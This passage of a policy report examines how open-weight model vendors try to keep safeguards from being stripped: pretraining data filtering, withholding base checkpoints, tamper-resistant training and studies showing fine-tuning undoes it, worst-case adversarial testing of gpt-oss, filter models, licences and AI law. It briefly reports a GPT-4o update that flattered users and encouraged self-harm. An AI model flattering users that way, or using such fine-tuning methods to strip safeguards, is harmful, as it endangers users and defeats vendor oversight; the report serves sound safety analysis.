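Only the vendor can keep knowledge out of a model by filtering its pretraining data, because the filtering has to happen before pretraining. A company that builds on Llama can't filter the data Meta used to train it. Filtering the data for a new release also doesn't change the older models that many people still use.

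A person looking for help with something dangerous can choose among vendors as well as versions. If five companies release equally capable models and four of them filter their pretraining data, that person can use the fifth company's model. Filtering would still slow down anyone who had access only to a filtered model, but it limits determined misuse only to the extent that all vendors of strong models do it.

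Companies and researchers that publish training data also have some influence. Many developers train on the same public collections of web text, and *Position* points out that filtering such a collection can change the models of developers who don't know it was filtered. This could spread protection with little effort, but any developer could undo it by adding scientific papers from other sources, as most serious developers do.

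More people can shape a model's behaviour. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that a third party could take an existing base checkpoint and train it a little further on good examples. O'Brien reports that the team is already running late-stage training experiments on Nemotron 3, an open model with 120 billion parameters. But a third party's safer version is another derivative, which users have to choose over the original.

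Vendors have reasons to hesitate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments with pretraining data as expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 GPU-hours per run for a model far smaller than the leading ones. If a filter damages a useful ability, the vendor may have to pretrain again, which takes much longer than redoing chat tuning.

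### What vendors disclose

Google, Meta and OpenAI have all reported some safety filtering of pretraining data for open-weight models. OpenAI is the most specific about the hazard. It reused an existing filter for gpt-oss's biosecurity filtering, according to the model card as quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Google's report on Gemma 2 describes "considerable safety filtering" meant to reduce the chance that the base and chat checkpoints produce harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues also cite Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 4 among models whose developers mention filtering.

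According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of these developers says precisely what it removed, how much, how, or with what effect. A developer that claims to have filtered its data could have done anything from blocking a list of pornographic websites to following the full procedure in Deep Ignorance. Outsiders can't tell how much the gpt-oss filter achieved without an unfiltered version of the model for comparison.

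Alibaba matters most here because more new derivatives are built from Qwen than from any other model family. The passages quoted above from the Qwen2 report describe filtering for quality and adding instruction data, neither of which targets hazardous knowledge. In a 2025 post in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien reported seeing little from open-model developers about data filtering.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal information from the data before pretraining, and says that filters for specific harms will come later. Removing this material protects privacy and may make the model more polite, but it would not stop the model from learning about pathogens.

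Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of Deep Ignorance's authors, told Fortune that the large companies could easily do this work but reveal little about their pretraining because of competition and copyright concerns. Neither reason would prevent a vendor from publishing the share of documents its filter removed and the model's score on a public test such as WMDP-Bio. With those two figures, a builder choosing between base checkpoints could at least see which vendors had tried to keep hazardous knowledge out and roughly how well they had succeeded.

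## Release choices, hardened tuning and separate filters

After pretraining, a vendor can withhold the base checkpoint, harden the chat tuning against later changes, test how dangerous a modified copy could become, or publish a separate filter. Withholding the base checkpoint and publishing a filter mainly help people who never meant to avoid the vendor's safety work. Hardened tuning has so far failed to withstand deliberate removal. Worst-case testing accounts for deliberate removal, but it protects people only if the vendor is willing to withhold a model.

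| Measure | Users of base checkpoints | Ordinary fine-tuners | People who remove safeguards on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No published base checkpoint | Moves some of them to chat checkpoints | Affects those who would have started from the base | Very little effect |
| Hardened tuning | No effect unless the vendor hardens the base too | Some benefit in tests | No lasting effect so far |
| Worst-case testing | Helps if the vendor acts on a bad result | Helps if the vendor acts on a bad result | Helps if the vendor acts on a bad result |
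| Separate filter | Helps if the deployer runs it | Helps if the deployer runs it | No effect on a private copy |

### Withholding the base checkpoint

The gpt-oss release consisted of two reasoning models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), and included no base checkpoint. Alibaba withholds some of its larger base checkpoints. In its 2025 Qwen3 generation, it published them for models with up to 14 billion parameters and for one with 30 billion, but not for the two largest, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B. It still published small base checkpoints in 2026, including Qwen3.5-9B-Base.

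Competition may matter as much as safety when vendors decide whether to release a base checkpoint. DeepSeek turned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B base checkpoint into a reasoning model that has had more downloads than Alibaba's own chat version. Keeping a base checkpoint private makes this harder for competitors.

Publishing only chat checkpoints could have had a large effect on the average user. In the middle case of the download estimate above, bypass makes up 20% of downloads, and base checkpoints account for about three-quarters of that. If everyone had used chat checkpoints instead, bypass would make up under 5% of downloads. No vendor can achieve this now because the old base checkpoints are still online.

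Withholding the base checkpoint doesn't prevent people from making a released model behave like a base model again. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* describes a version modified by the researcher Jack Morris that behaves much like a base model. Morris did not claim to have recovered OpenAI's original base weights. Someone who just wants a model with fewer restrictions has little reason to care about that difference, though it matters to a scientist who wants to know what pretraining alone produced.

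A base checkpoint isn't a much better starting point for misuse than a chat model. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the safeguards of 21 open-weight models and scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (specific and convincing help). Qwen3-4B scored at most 0.85, and its base version at most 0.89. Among the Llama 3 models, the chat versions tended to score slightly higher than the base versions, apparently because they wrote better answers.

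Withholding base checkpoints mainly hurts researchers and companies that do their own tuning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero experiment and the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 models both depended on base checkpoints, as does much research on model refusals. Hawkins and colleagues, for example, could not compare their fine-tuned versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 with a base checkpoint because Microsoft had released none. Researchers who need a large base checkpoint can still use DeepSeek-V3-Base or Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Base, so if one vendor withholds its checkpoint, they may switch to another vendor.

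Some people may download a base checkpoint only because it has the shortest name, so clearer names might achieve part of the same benefit with almost no effort.

### Training against simulated changes

Ordinary chat tuning teaches a model to refuse as released. Hardened tuning, which researchers call tamper-resistant training, tries to make those refusals last after somebody changes the model's weights.

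The vendor makes a copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples and records how far each weight moved. It then goes back to the original and adjusts it so that the model would still behave safely if its weights moved in the same way. The vendor repeats the two steps many times, simulating a new change in each round. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) states the aim in a simple form. If θ stands for the model's weights, δ for the simulated change and L for the loss on examples of safe answers, training minimises

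α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ).

The first term rewards safe behaviour after the change, and the second rewards safe behaviour before it. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight.

In the earlier made-up model, "I can't" led "Here is" by 2 points, and fine-tuning that raised "Here is" by 3 points cut the probability of refusing from 88% to 27%. If the vendor simulated that change and trained the model against it, the original lead could widen to 5 points. The same fine-tuning would then leave a lead of 2 points, and the model would still refuse 88% of the time. But a user could fine-tune the model further than the vendor simulated, and raising "Here is" by 6 points would bring the probability of refusing back down to 27%.

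### The 2024 results and their re-evaluation

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported the first strong results for a language model. Their method, TAR, averages over several simulated attacks and adds a term that penalises the loss of ordinary abilities. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mainly to suppress knowledge related to weapons and hacking, then tried to restore that knowledge with up to 26 different fine-tuning runs, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows average accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where random guessing would score 25%.

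| Subject | Hazardous questions, original model | Hazardous questions, TAR model after fine-tuning | General knowledge, original model | General knowledge, TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

TAR's protection lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a loss few vendors would accept in a product. It was also much less effective at protecting refusals than at restricting harmful knowledge. After hostile fine-tuning, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers from the hardened model succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the original model. The hardened model scored 6.3 out of 10 for conversation quality, compared with 8.1 for the original.

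Within months, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used the original code to repeat three of the biosecurity tests on the hardened model that Tamirisa and colleagues had released. They changed only the order of the training examples, making it random. In the best of five runs of each test, accuracy rose above 60%, close to that of the unprotected model. The original study had reported no recovery in two of the three tests.

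Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless biology text largely restored the hazardous knowledge. The harmless text could not have taught the model that material, so TAR must have hidden the knowledge without removing it. Training on harmless text had no such effect on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models.

A second defence, RepNoise, did no better. Its developers had reported that a protected Llama 2 model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples, of a kind earlier research had linked to weaker refusals, undid much of the protection. RepNoise might therefore fail even when a builder has no bad intentions.

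Part of the problem was how researchers reported their results. Qi and colleagues counted 28 fine-tuning runs in the TAR study's biosecurity tests. Twenty of them used the same dataset with different settings, and the main result was an average over all 28. An average is a poor measure of security when an attacker needs only one run to work. Qi and colleagues compare a good security claim to the rating on a safe, which might certify that it withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A vendor could make a similarly limited promise about a model, but it would have to specify the tools and the time.

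### What has changed since

By late 2025, independent testers had confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, although developers of defences often reported thousands or tens of thousands. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step attack cost about $200. At that rate, several hundred steps on a model of similar size would cost less than $20. The post's author knew of no rigorous study of whether larger models are more or less resistant.

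TamperBench tested these defences more severely and uniformly. For each model and type of tampering, Hossain and colleagues searched through 40 combinations of settings and counted only results in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general ability. All 21 models, including five with hardened safeguards, reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. The TAR model's worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's, but its general-ability score before any tampering was only 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model.

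Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. Four of the defences hardly changed the average harmfulness score of either Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Qwen3-8B after deliberate tampering. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama model and had no effect on the other two models.

Defences worked better against weaker tampering. In one test, training lasted at most 64 steps and only 2% of the examples were harmful, roughly what might happen if a builder used a carelessly assembled dataset. A defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but the Llama 3 base checkpoint's score fell only to 0.41. Hossain and colleagues had tuned Booster against this kind of test, so it might do less well against a different dataset. When the training data was entirely harmless, another defence reduced the average score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct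 from 0.35 to 0.26.

The 2026 paper with the simple objective above reports further progress on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its method, PATCHER, simulates longer attacks than earlier methods and reuses each simulated change for many training steps to save computing time. After full fine-tuning on one harmful dataset, the hardened model complied with 18% of requests in a standard test set, compared with 56% for a model with ordinary safety tuning. After fine-tuning on another dataset, the figures were 71% and 76%. The reductions of 53% to 68% in the paper's summary all come from the first dataset, on which the method did best. TAR did worse than ordinary tuning in the same tests.

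PATCHER needs the kind of outside testing that TAR went through, and researchers now have better tools for it. *TamperTest* measures a model's safety throughout a fine-tuning run instead of only before and after, so it can distinguish a defence that fails almost immediately from one that fails near the end. The length of the run matters too, because defences can wear away as training continues, which *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines.

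For now, hardened tuning makes more sense as protection against accidents than against attackers. Builders can guard against accidents more simply by mixing safety examples into their own data, but hardened tuning requires nothing of them. It has no effect when someone starts from an unhardened base checkpoint, so a vendor that publishes one alongside a hardened chat checkpoint leaves an easy way around the defence.

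Large vendors don't appear to have adopted tamper-resistant training. *Open Technical Problems* examined the documentation for the most-downloaded 2025 model from each of ten developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI, and found no mention of it. Some may use it without saying so, but they have a good reason to avoid it, because it made models less capable in published tests.

### Testing the worst case before release

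A vendor that can't stop people from removing safeguards can still test what the model could do without them. Most safety tests are run only on the model as released, including its refusals, so they provide little evidence of what a modified copy might do.

OpenAI ran a worst-case test before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled adversary who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that refused almost nothing and kept its general ability. They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking, using specialist data and the same training methods that OpenAI used for its own reasoning models. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

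OpenAI wanted to know whether a modified gpt-oss could reach what the company calls "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. It also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

In biology, the modified model scored lower than OpenAI's closed model o3 on three of four internal tests and one point higher on the fourth. OpenAI had already judged o3 below the High level. In four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the modified model did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. The modified model was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

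The hacking version improved very little. It scored below o3 on competition problems, and neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too early, which extra training in security did not fix.

The modified gpt-oss generally did better on the biology tests than the other open models, including Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, though often by a small margin. Without the extra training and web browsing, gpt-oss scored the same as or close to another open model on most tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group agreed that the modified model did not reach the High level, and the findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

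The comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not give the rival models the same extra training. But the tests may have understated how capable the model could be made. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and OpenAI did not restore the biology text it had filtered out before pretraining. Restoring that text might have made little difference, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on roughly twice as much of some biology data.

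A deeper weakness of comparing a new model with those already available is that small increases in capability can add up. If each new open model scores 3 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous skills, and each vendor considers that increase too small to prevent release, the best open model will score 30 points higher after ten releases. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say that vendors should also consider absolute risk.

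This problem is more pressing now than in August 2025. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology that July. If open models trail closed ones by about four months, as Mozilla estimates, the strongest open models have probably passed that level. A vendor that repeated the study today might be able to justify a release only by pointing to other open models.

Few vendors seem to run such tests. Of the ten models in the documentation review, only gpt-oss had reported results for modified versions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) calls worst-case testing of adversarially fine-tuned models a necessary step before open-weight release. It also says developers should plan for the whole range of versions that others might make.

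Vendors can learn more about a model by releasing it in stages, for example by offering it through their own API before publishing the weights. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluation found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss, because the weights are public. None of the ten developers in the review mentions staged release.

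Worst-case testing protects users only if the vendor acts on the results. After a bad result, the vendor can cancel the release, publish a smaller model, or filter its pretraining data and retrain from scratch. Cancelling is the surest way to keep the model from people who would remove its safeguards, though they may still be able to get other vendors' models.

### Separate filter models

A filter model checks whether text breaks a policy, and an application can run it on both the user's message and the main model's answer. The filter needs only the text, so it works equally well with a base checkpoint, a merge or a fine-tuned model that has lost its refusals.

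Meta has published a series of safety filters, called Llama Guard, since 2023. Alibaba offers Qwen3Guard, IBM offers Granite Guardian and NVIDIA offers NemoGuard. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight filters made by fine-tuning the gpt-oss models. The developer writes a policy in ordinary language, rather than relying on a fixed list of forbidden topics, and the filter reasons about whether a message complies with it.

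Filters that follow a written policy suit the large role-play market, where an operator may want to allow erotica about adults but block any sexual content involving children. The operator could choose a main model that rarely refuses and rely on the filter to enforce the policy.

This flexibility makes the filters slower and means they need more computing power. TechInformed reports that, according to OpenAI, classifiers trained on many labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks, and that the computing power and time required can make it impractical to check every message. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model has 20 billion parameters and fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. A 4-bit copy of a 7-billion-parameter chat model needs several times less memory, so a hobbyist's filter could be much larger than the model it checks. Smaller filters exist, including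 a Qwen3Guard model with 0.6 billion parameters.

There seem to be no public figures on how many applications run a filter. Download counts for filter models don't show whether anyone switched the filter on or which model it was checking. OpenAI developed gpt-oss-safeguard with early feedback from four organisations, including the chat platform Discord, but that is little evidence of wider use.

How widely a filter is used probably matters more than how accurate it is. Suppose that fine-tuned models comply with 60% of harmful requests, that a filter catches 90% of the harmful answers, and that a fifth of all use goes through the filter. Users would then get harmful answers to about 49% of harmful requests. Raising the filter's catch rate to 99% would lower that only to 48%, but doubling the share of use that goes through the filter would lower it to 38%.

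Vendors could increase the use of filters by including one in the ready-made commands on a model's download page, so that builders would have to remove it instead of add it. Companies that host models could turn one on by default, which would also cover customers who bring their own fine-tuned versions. Neither step would affect someone who runs a model at home with its safety measures removed.

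## Licences and legal duties for people who modify models

A vendor can't control a downloaded copy of its model, but it can still set legal conditions on its use. Some licences forbid harmful uses and require anyone who publishes a derivative to pass those restrictions on. But people who modify models often drop the restrictions, and several popular model families now use licences that don't restrict use at all. The main AI laws in the EU, California and New York put duties on developers that train very large models, and ordinary fine-tuners fall far below the thresholds.

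### How a licence travels with the weights

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires anyone who fine-tunes a Llama 4 model and publishes the result to start the new model's name with "Llama" and include a notice file that names the licence. They must also supply a copy of the agreement and display "Built with Llama" in related product materials, according to the summary in *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). The same duties apply to anyone who modifies and publishes the new model, so in theory the terms reach every later model derived from it.

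The agreement also binds users to Meta's acceptable use policy, which bans uses such as fraud, malware and weapons development. Since Llama 3.2, the policy has banned deliberately removing safety measures. People who publish "uncensored" versions of recent Llama models are therefore breaching its terms. Meta can terminate their licence, after which they must stop using the model and delete it.

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover Gemma models before Gemma 4, require more of the builder. Anyone who distributes a derivative must include the use restrictions as an enforceable provision in their own agreement with recipients. As Laufer and colleagues point out, the restrictions cover sexually explicit content, including "sexual chatbots". This prohibits one of the main purposes for which people publish modified models.

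Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard software licences, and neither restricts what people use a model for. Someone who modifies a model under either licence mainly has to keep the licence text and copyright notices with the files.

| Term | Llama 4 | Gemma before version 4 | Apache 2.0 | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Those in Meta's use policy | Those in Google's use policy | None | None |
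| What a published derivative must include | Agreement, notice file, "Built with Llama" | Agreement, notice file, notes of changes, binding use restrictions | Licence text, existing notices, notes of changes | Licence text and copyright notice |
| Naming rule | Name starts with "Llama" | None | None | None |
| Limit on large companies | Separate licence above 700 million monthly users | None | None | None |
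| Termination | Meta can end the licence after a breach | Google can end the licence after a breach | Patent rights end if the user brings certain patent lawsuits | No termination clause |

Licence rights can also depend on location. *The Llama 4 Herd* notes that Meta's terms grant no rights in the multimodal Llama 4 models to people living in the EU or companies based there, except as end users of products that contain the models. A fine-tuner living in Berlin therefore has no licence to modify these models, even for a harmless purpose.

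### What recent releases require

Google dropped its use restrictions for the newest generation of Gemma models. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced that the models would use the Apache 2.0 licence and described that licence's terms for modification and reuse as well understood. According to Google, developers had by then downloaded earlier Gemma models more than 400 million times and published over 100,000 variants. The old terms still apply to those earlier models.

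Alibaba mostly uses Apache 2.0 for Qwen, but *RankLLM* (2026) lists Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the most-downloaded chat checkpoints, under a research licence that forbids commercial use. Alibaba also publishes a usage policy for Qwen. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found that neither the model cards nor the licences mention this policy, so a builder could read both without learning that it exists.

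DeepSeek released some models under its own licence, which restricts how they can be used, but released the V3-0324 update under MIT. Moonshot released Kimi K2 under a modified MIT licence, which requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name in their interface. This branding rule does not restrict harmful uses. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* says the "Modified MIT" licence on some Kimi models is neither MIT nor open source.

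Terms can change between releases in the same family, so a builder needs to read the licence for the exact checkpoint. A model built from another developer's model may also carry that developer's terms. Chae and colleagues note that DeepSeek's distilled models carry both an MIT licence and the terms of the models DeepSeek started from. Meta's terms therefore still apply to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B.

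That model also shows how loosely people follow the naming rule. Meta's Llama 3 licence prohibited people from using the model to improve other language models. Meta dropped this ban in Llama 3.1, according to *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), and later licences allow such training if the new model's name starts with "Llama". DeepSeek put "Llama" near the end of the name, so its model, which has millions of downloads, breaks the rule unless Meta gave permission.

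Some developers choose permissive licences because they doubt that restrictions work. The Japanese project LLM-jp released its latest models under Apache 2.0. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) argues that people who intend misuse may ignore a licence, while restrictions can hinder responsible users. This is a fair argument about determined misusers, but a restriction may still influence a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect. Google and Alibaba give up that influence by using permissive licences.

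### What happens to the terms in derivatives

Laufer and colleagues compared the licence labels of parent models and their derivatives across 320,065 pairs on Hugging Face. The labels differed in 15% of pairs, or about 48,000, and the changes were mostly from restrictive licences towards permissive ones. For example, when a derivative of a model under the Gemma licence had a different label, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which passes on Google's restrictions.

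A builder can't make a Llama derivative's licence permissive by changing its label. As RedMonk puts it, people can't pass on rights they don't have. Someone who downloads the derivative and trusts the label may breach Meta's terms without knowing they apply.

A label can change without a breach of the licence. An adapter's maker may intend the Apache label to cover only the added weights, in which case the user still has to accept the parent model's licence. Vendors can also give permission privately. The 15% is therefore better evidence of how often labels change than of how often people break licence terms.

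Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers want openness more than they fear legal action, but carelessness is at least as plausible an explanation. About 30% of the derivatives have model cards marked as automatically generated, and some of the software that writes these cards may fill in a default licence.

People also neglect the easy duties. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD) and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Copying a text file into a folder takes almost no effort and adds no restrictions, so a wish to escape restrictions can't explain this. Many uploaders seem to treat the licence as a label to pick from a menu.

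### Models with no licence

RedMonk scanned about 2.9 million uploaded models in early 2026 and found that almost 70% had no licence. Of the rest, more than two-thirds had a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open source. Apache 2.0 was about 2.5 times as common as MIT.

Missing licences are less common among popular models. Chen and colleagues found no licence on 28.3% of the text-generation models in their audit. In Chae and colleagues' data from January 2026, 15% of the 500 most-downloaded models had none. The three samples cover different dates and types of model, but a lower rate among popular models makes sense because established companies publish many of them and hobbyists publish most of the others.

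The owner of a copyrighted work keeps all rights by default, so a model published without a licence isn't free to use. A cautious company would avoid such a model, but a hobbyist is more likely to download it anyway. If the parent model had use restrictions, they still apply in principle, but the hobbyist won't find them on the modified model's page.

### Are use restrictions becoming more common?

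Longpre and colleagues looked at licences by downloads, which gives popular models more weight. Their figures don't show licences with use policies replacing open ones in recent years, although a caption in the study says that they mainly are, which seems to contradict the drift towards permissive labels.

| Licence type, share of downloads | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open use | 54.1% | 55.1% |
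| With a use policy | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| No documented licence | 29.5% | 31.2% |

The share of downloads covered by use policies fell by a third, while the share of open licences barely moved. The caption may describe an earlier change. Developers began writing use restrictions into model licences on a large scale around 2022, with the BLOOM language model and the image generator Stable Diffusion, so the share covered by use policies must have risen before 2023.

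Derivatives could have drifted away from use-restricted licences even if those licences had kept gaining downloads, because download shares mostly reflect the terms vendors choose. Suppose a vendor releases a model under a restrictive licence and people download it 100 million times. Other people publish 1,000 derivatives, which get 500 downloads each, and label 200 of them Apache 2.0. A fifth of the derivatives have then lost the restrictions, but those 200 account for only 0.1% of all downloads. Comparing each derivative's licence with its parent's shows what the thousands of people who modify models do with the vendors' terms.

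Vendors appear to be placing fewer restrictions on their models. In Chae and colleagues' sample, 61.4% of the models had permissive licences and 21.2% had a use policy. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample and Gemma models 3.4%, and Google has since moved the Gemma family to Apache 2.0. As people replace older Llama and Gemma models with newer Qwen and Gemma ones, use policies will probably cover a smaller share of downloads.

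### From models to applications

Licence terms are even less visible in the software that people build on models. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the licences of models on Hugging Face with those of the GitHub repositories whose code loads them. It classifies 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a repository as licence conflicts. In most of these, an application with a permissive licence used a model with an AI-specific one, such as Llama's. Only 0.4% of links from models with AI-specific licences led to a repository with a licence of the same kind.

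The 35.5% probably overstates how often developers break licence terms. A developer can put an MIT licence on original code that downloads a Llama model when it runs, because the code and the weights are separate works. The researchers' method looks for the model's terms in the application's licence files and counts many such cases as conflicts. Applying two other sets of compatibility rules to the same stage gave conflict rates of 1.1% and 3.2%. Those rules were written for ordinary software and largely miss AI-specific restrictions, so the true rate could be well above 3%.

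The evidence that restrictions disappear from view is stronger. *Don't Trust the Label*, a follow-up by Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In chains where every part had a known licence, AI-specific licences carried over in 4.2% of the steps from model to application. The licence for StarCoder, a code-writing model, restricts certain uses, but 314 of the 321 StarCoder applications with a known licence no longer carried it.

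This sample is also limited to models whose makers list their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. Even so, a company that adopts one of these applications will usually find no sign of the vendor's use policy in the application's licence, so it may not know which rules to follow.

### Can vendors enforce their terms?

No court seems to have published a ruling that enforces an open-weight model's use restrictions against someone who modified the model. Vendors may have enforced them through private warnings or settlements, which would leave little public trace. Meta did use copyright law in March 2023 to get GitHub to take down a tool for downloading the leaked weights of its first Llama model. That takedown concerned unauthorised copying, so it doesn't show whether a court would uphold a use policy.

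Chae and colleagues explain that a vendor might lose a case over its use policy because such a policy normally binds people only if they agreed to it or at least had fair notice of it. American courts have been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to. Meta addresses this by requiring people to accept its licence before they can download Llama from its Hugging Face pages, but someone who gets a quantised copy from another account may never be asked to accept it.

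Copyright could give the vendor a claim even against people who never accepted the licence, because copying a protected work without permission is infringement. But it's unclear whether copyright protects model weights. Protection generally requires a human author, and a training program sets the weights. If courts decide that weights have no copyright, a licence will work only as a contract with people who accepted it.

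A separate use policy can also conflict with the licence. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights and sets conditions for redistribution but does not restrict use. Chae and colleagues argue that this leaves little room for a vendor to add restrictions in another document. Alibaba could therefore struggle to enforce Qwen's usage policy against someone who follows the Apache terms.

Detection is a bigger practical problem than any of these, because a vendor can't see what someone does with a downloaded copy. It can see public derivatives, including thousands of Llama models whose makers advertise in the descriptions that they removed the refusals. Suing individual hobbyists would cost far more than it could recover. A breach of the licence may still give a model hub grounds to remove a derivative, which is quicker and cheaper than suing.

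Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 written for models that includes a use policy in the licence. This would fix the conflict between documents and make it clearer to companies what they had agreed to, but it wouldn't help a vendor find someone who misuses a model at home.

### When EU law treats a modifier as a provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that trained it. These include documenting the model, having a policy for complying with copyright law and publishing a summary of the training data. The rules for such models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

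Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission set the approximate threshold at a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. For example, the provider must document the training data it added.

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, with 7.61 billion parameters and up to 18 trillion tokens, that gives about 8.2 × 10²³ operations. The threshold for a modifier is one third of that, or about 2.7 × 10²³ operations.

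| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Tokens processed | Operations | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 support conversations of 500 tokens, three passes | 3 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 0.00002% |
| Continued pretraining on a large collection of legal text | 50 billion | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 0.3% |
| Enough training to reach the threshold | 6 trillion | 2.7 × 10²³ | 33.3% |

The support company would have to do about two million times as much training to become a provider. Even the legal project, which few organisations could afford, would need 120 times as much. Reaching the threshold would take roughly 190,000 GPU-hours at the speed of O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining runs, or 12 times as long as one of those runs.

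Vendors don't always publish enough information for this calculation. If a modifier can't know or estimate the original compute, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead, which for most general-purpose models is a third of 10²³ operations. On a model the size of Qwen2.5-7B, that is about 730 billion tokens of further training, much less than 6 trillion but still far beyond ordinary fine-tuning.

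The Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to meet stricter duties, which include assessing and reducing serious risks. It presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Someone who modifies such a model takes on these duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, or more than a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original figure is unavailable. Very few organisations outside the large AI companies could use that much compute.

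The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act and don't bind the courts. The Commission can also revise the threshold, so a company planning a very large modification should check the current guidelines.

Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification affects safety. Removing a model's refusals takes little training, and O'Brien and colleagues' longest attempt to restore hazardous biology knowledge used only about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining. Neither modification would come near the compute threshold. The rule exempts thousands of small developers from paperwork designed for large companies, but also people who deliberately make a model less safe.

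Chae and colleagues explain that, under the Act, providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are generally exempt from the duty to supply technical documentation to companies that build on it. Models with systemic risk don't get this exemption. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence with limits based on the number of users doesn't qualify, which seems to exclude Llama's. The Act therefore gives vendors one more reason to choose Apache 2.0 or MIT over a licence with restrictions.

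Someone who modifies a model but doesn't count as a model provider can still have duties under other parts of the Act, depending on what the finished system does. For example, a company that fine-tunes a small model to screen job applicants comes under the rules for high-risk systems, however little training it did.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 120 times the estimated total for Qwen2.5-7B. These developers must publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

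SB 53 doesn't appear to apply to a hobbyist who trains an adapter for a model that is already above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The law adds later fine-tuning to the total, but it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person used or intends to use, and the hobbyist uses far less than the threshold.

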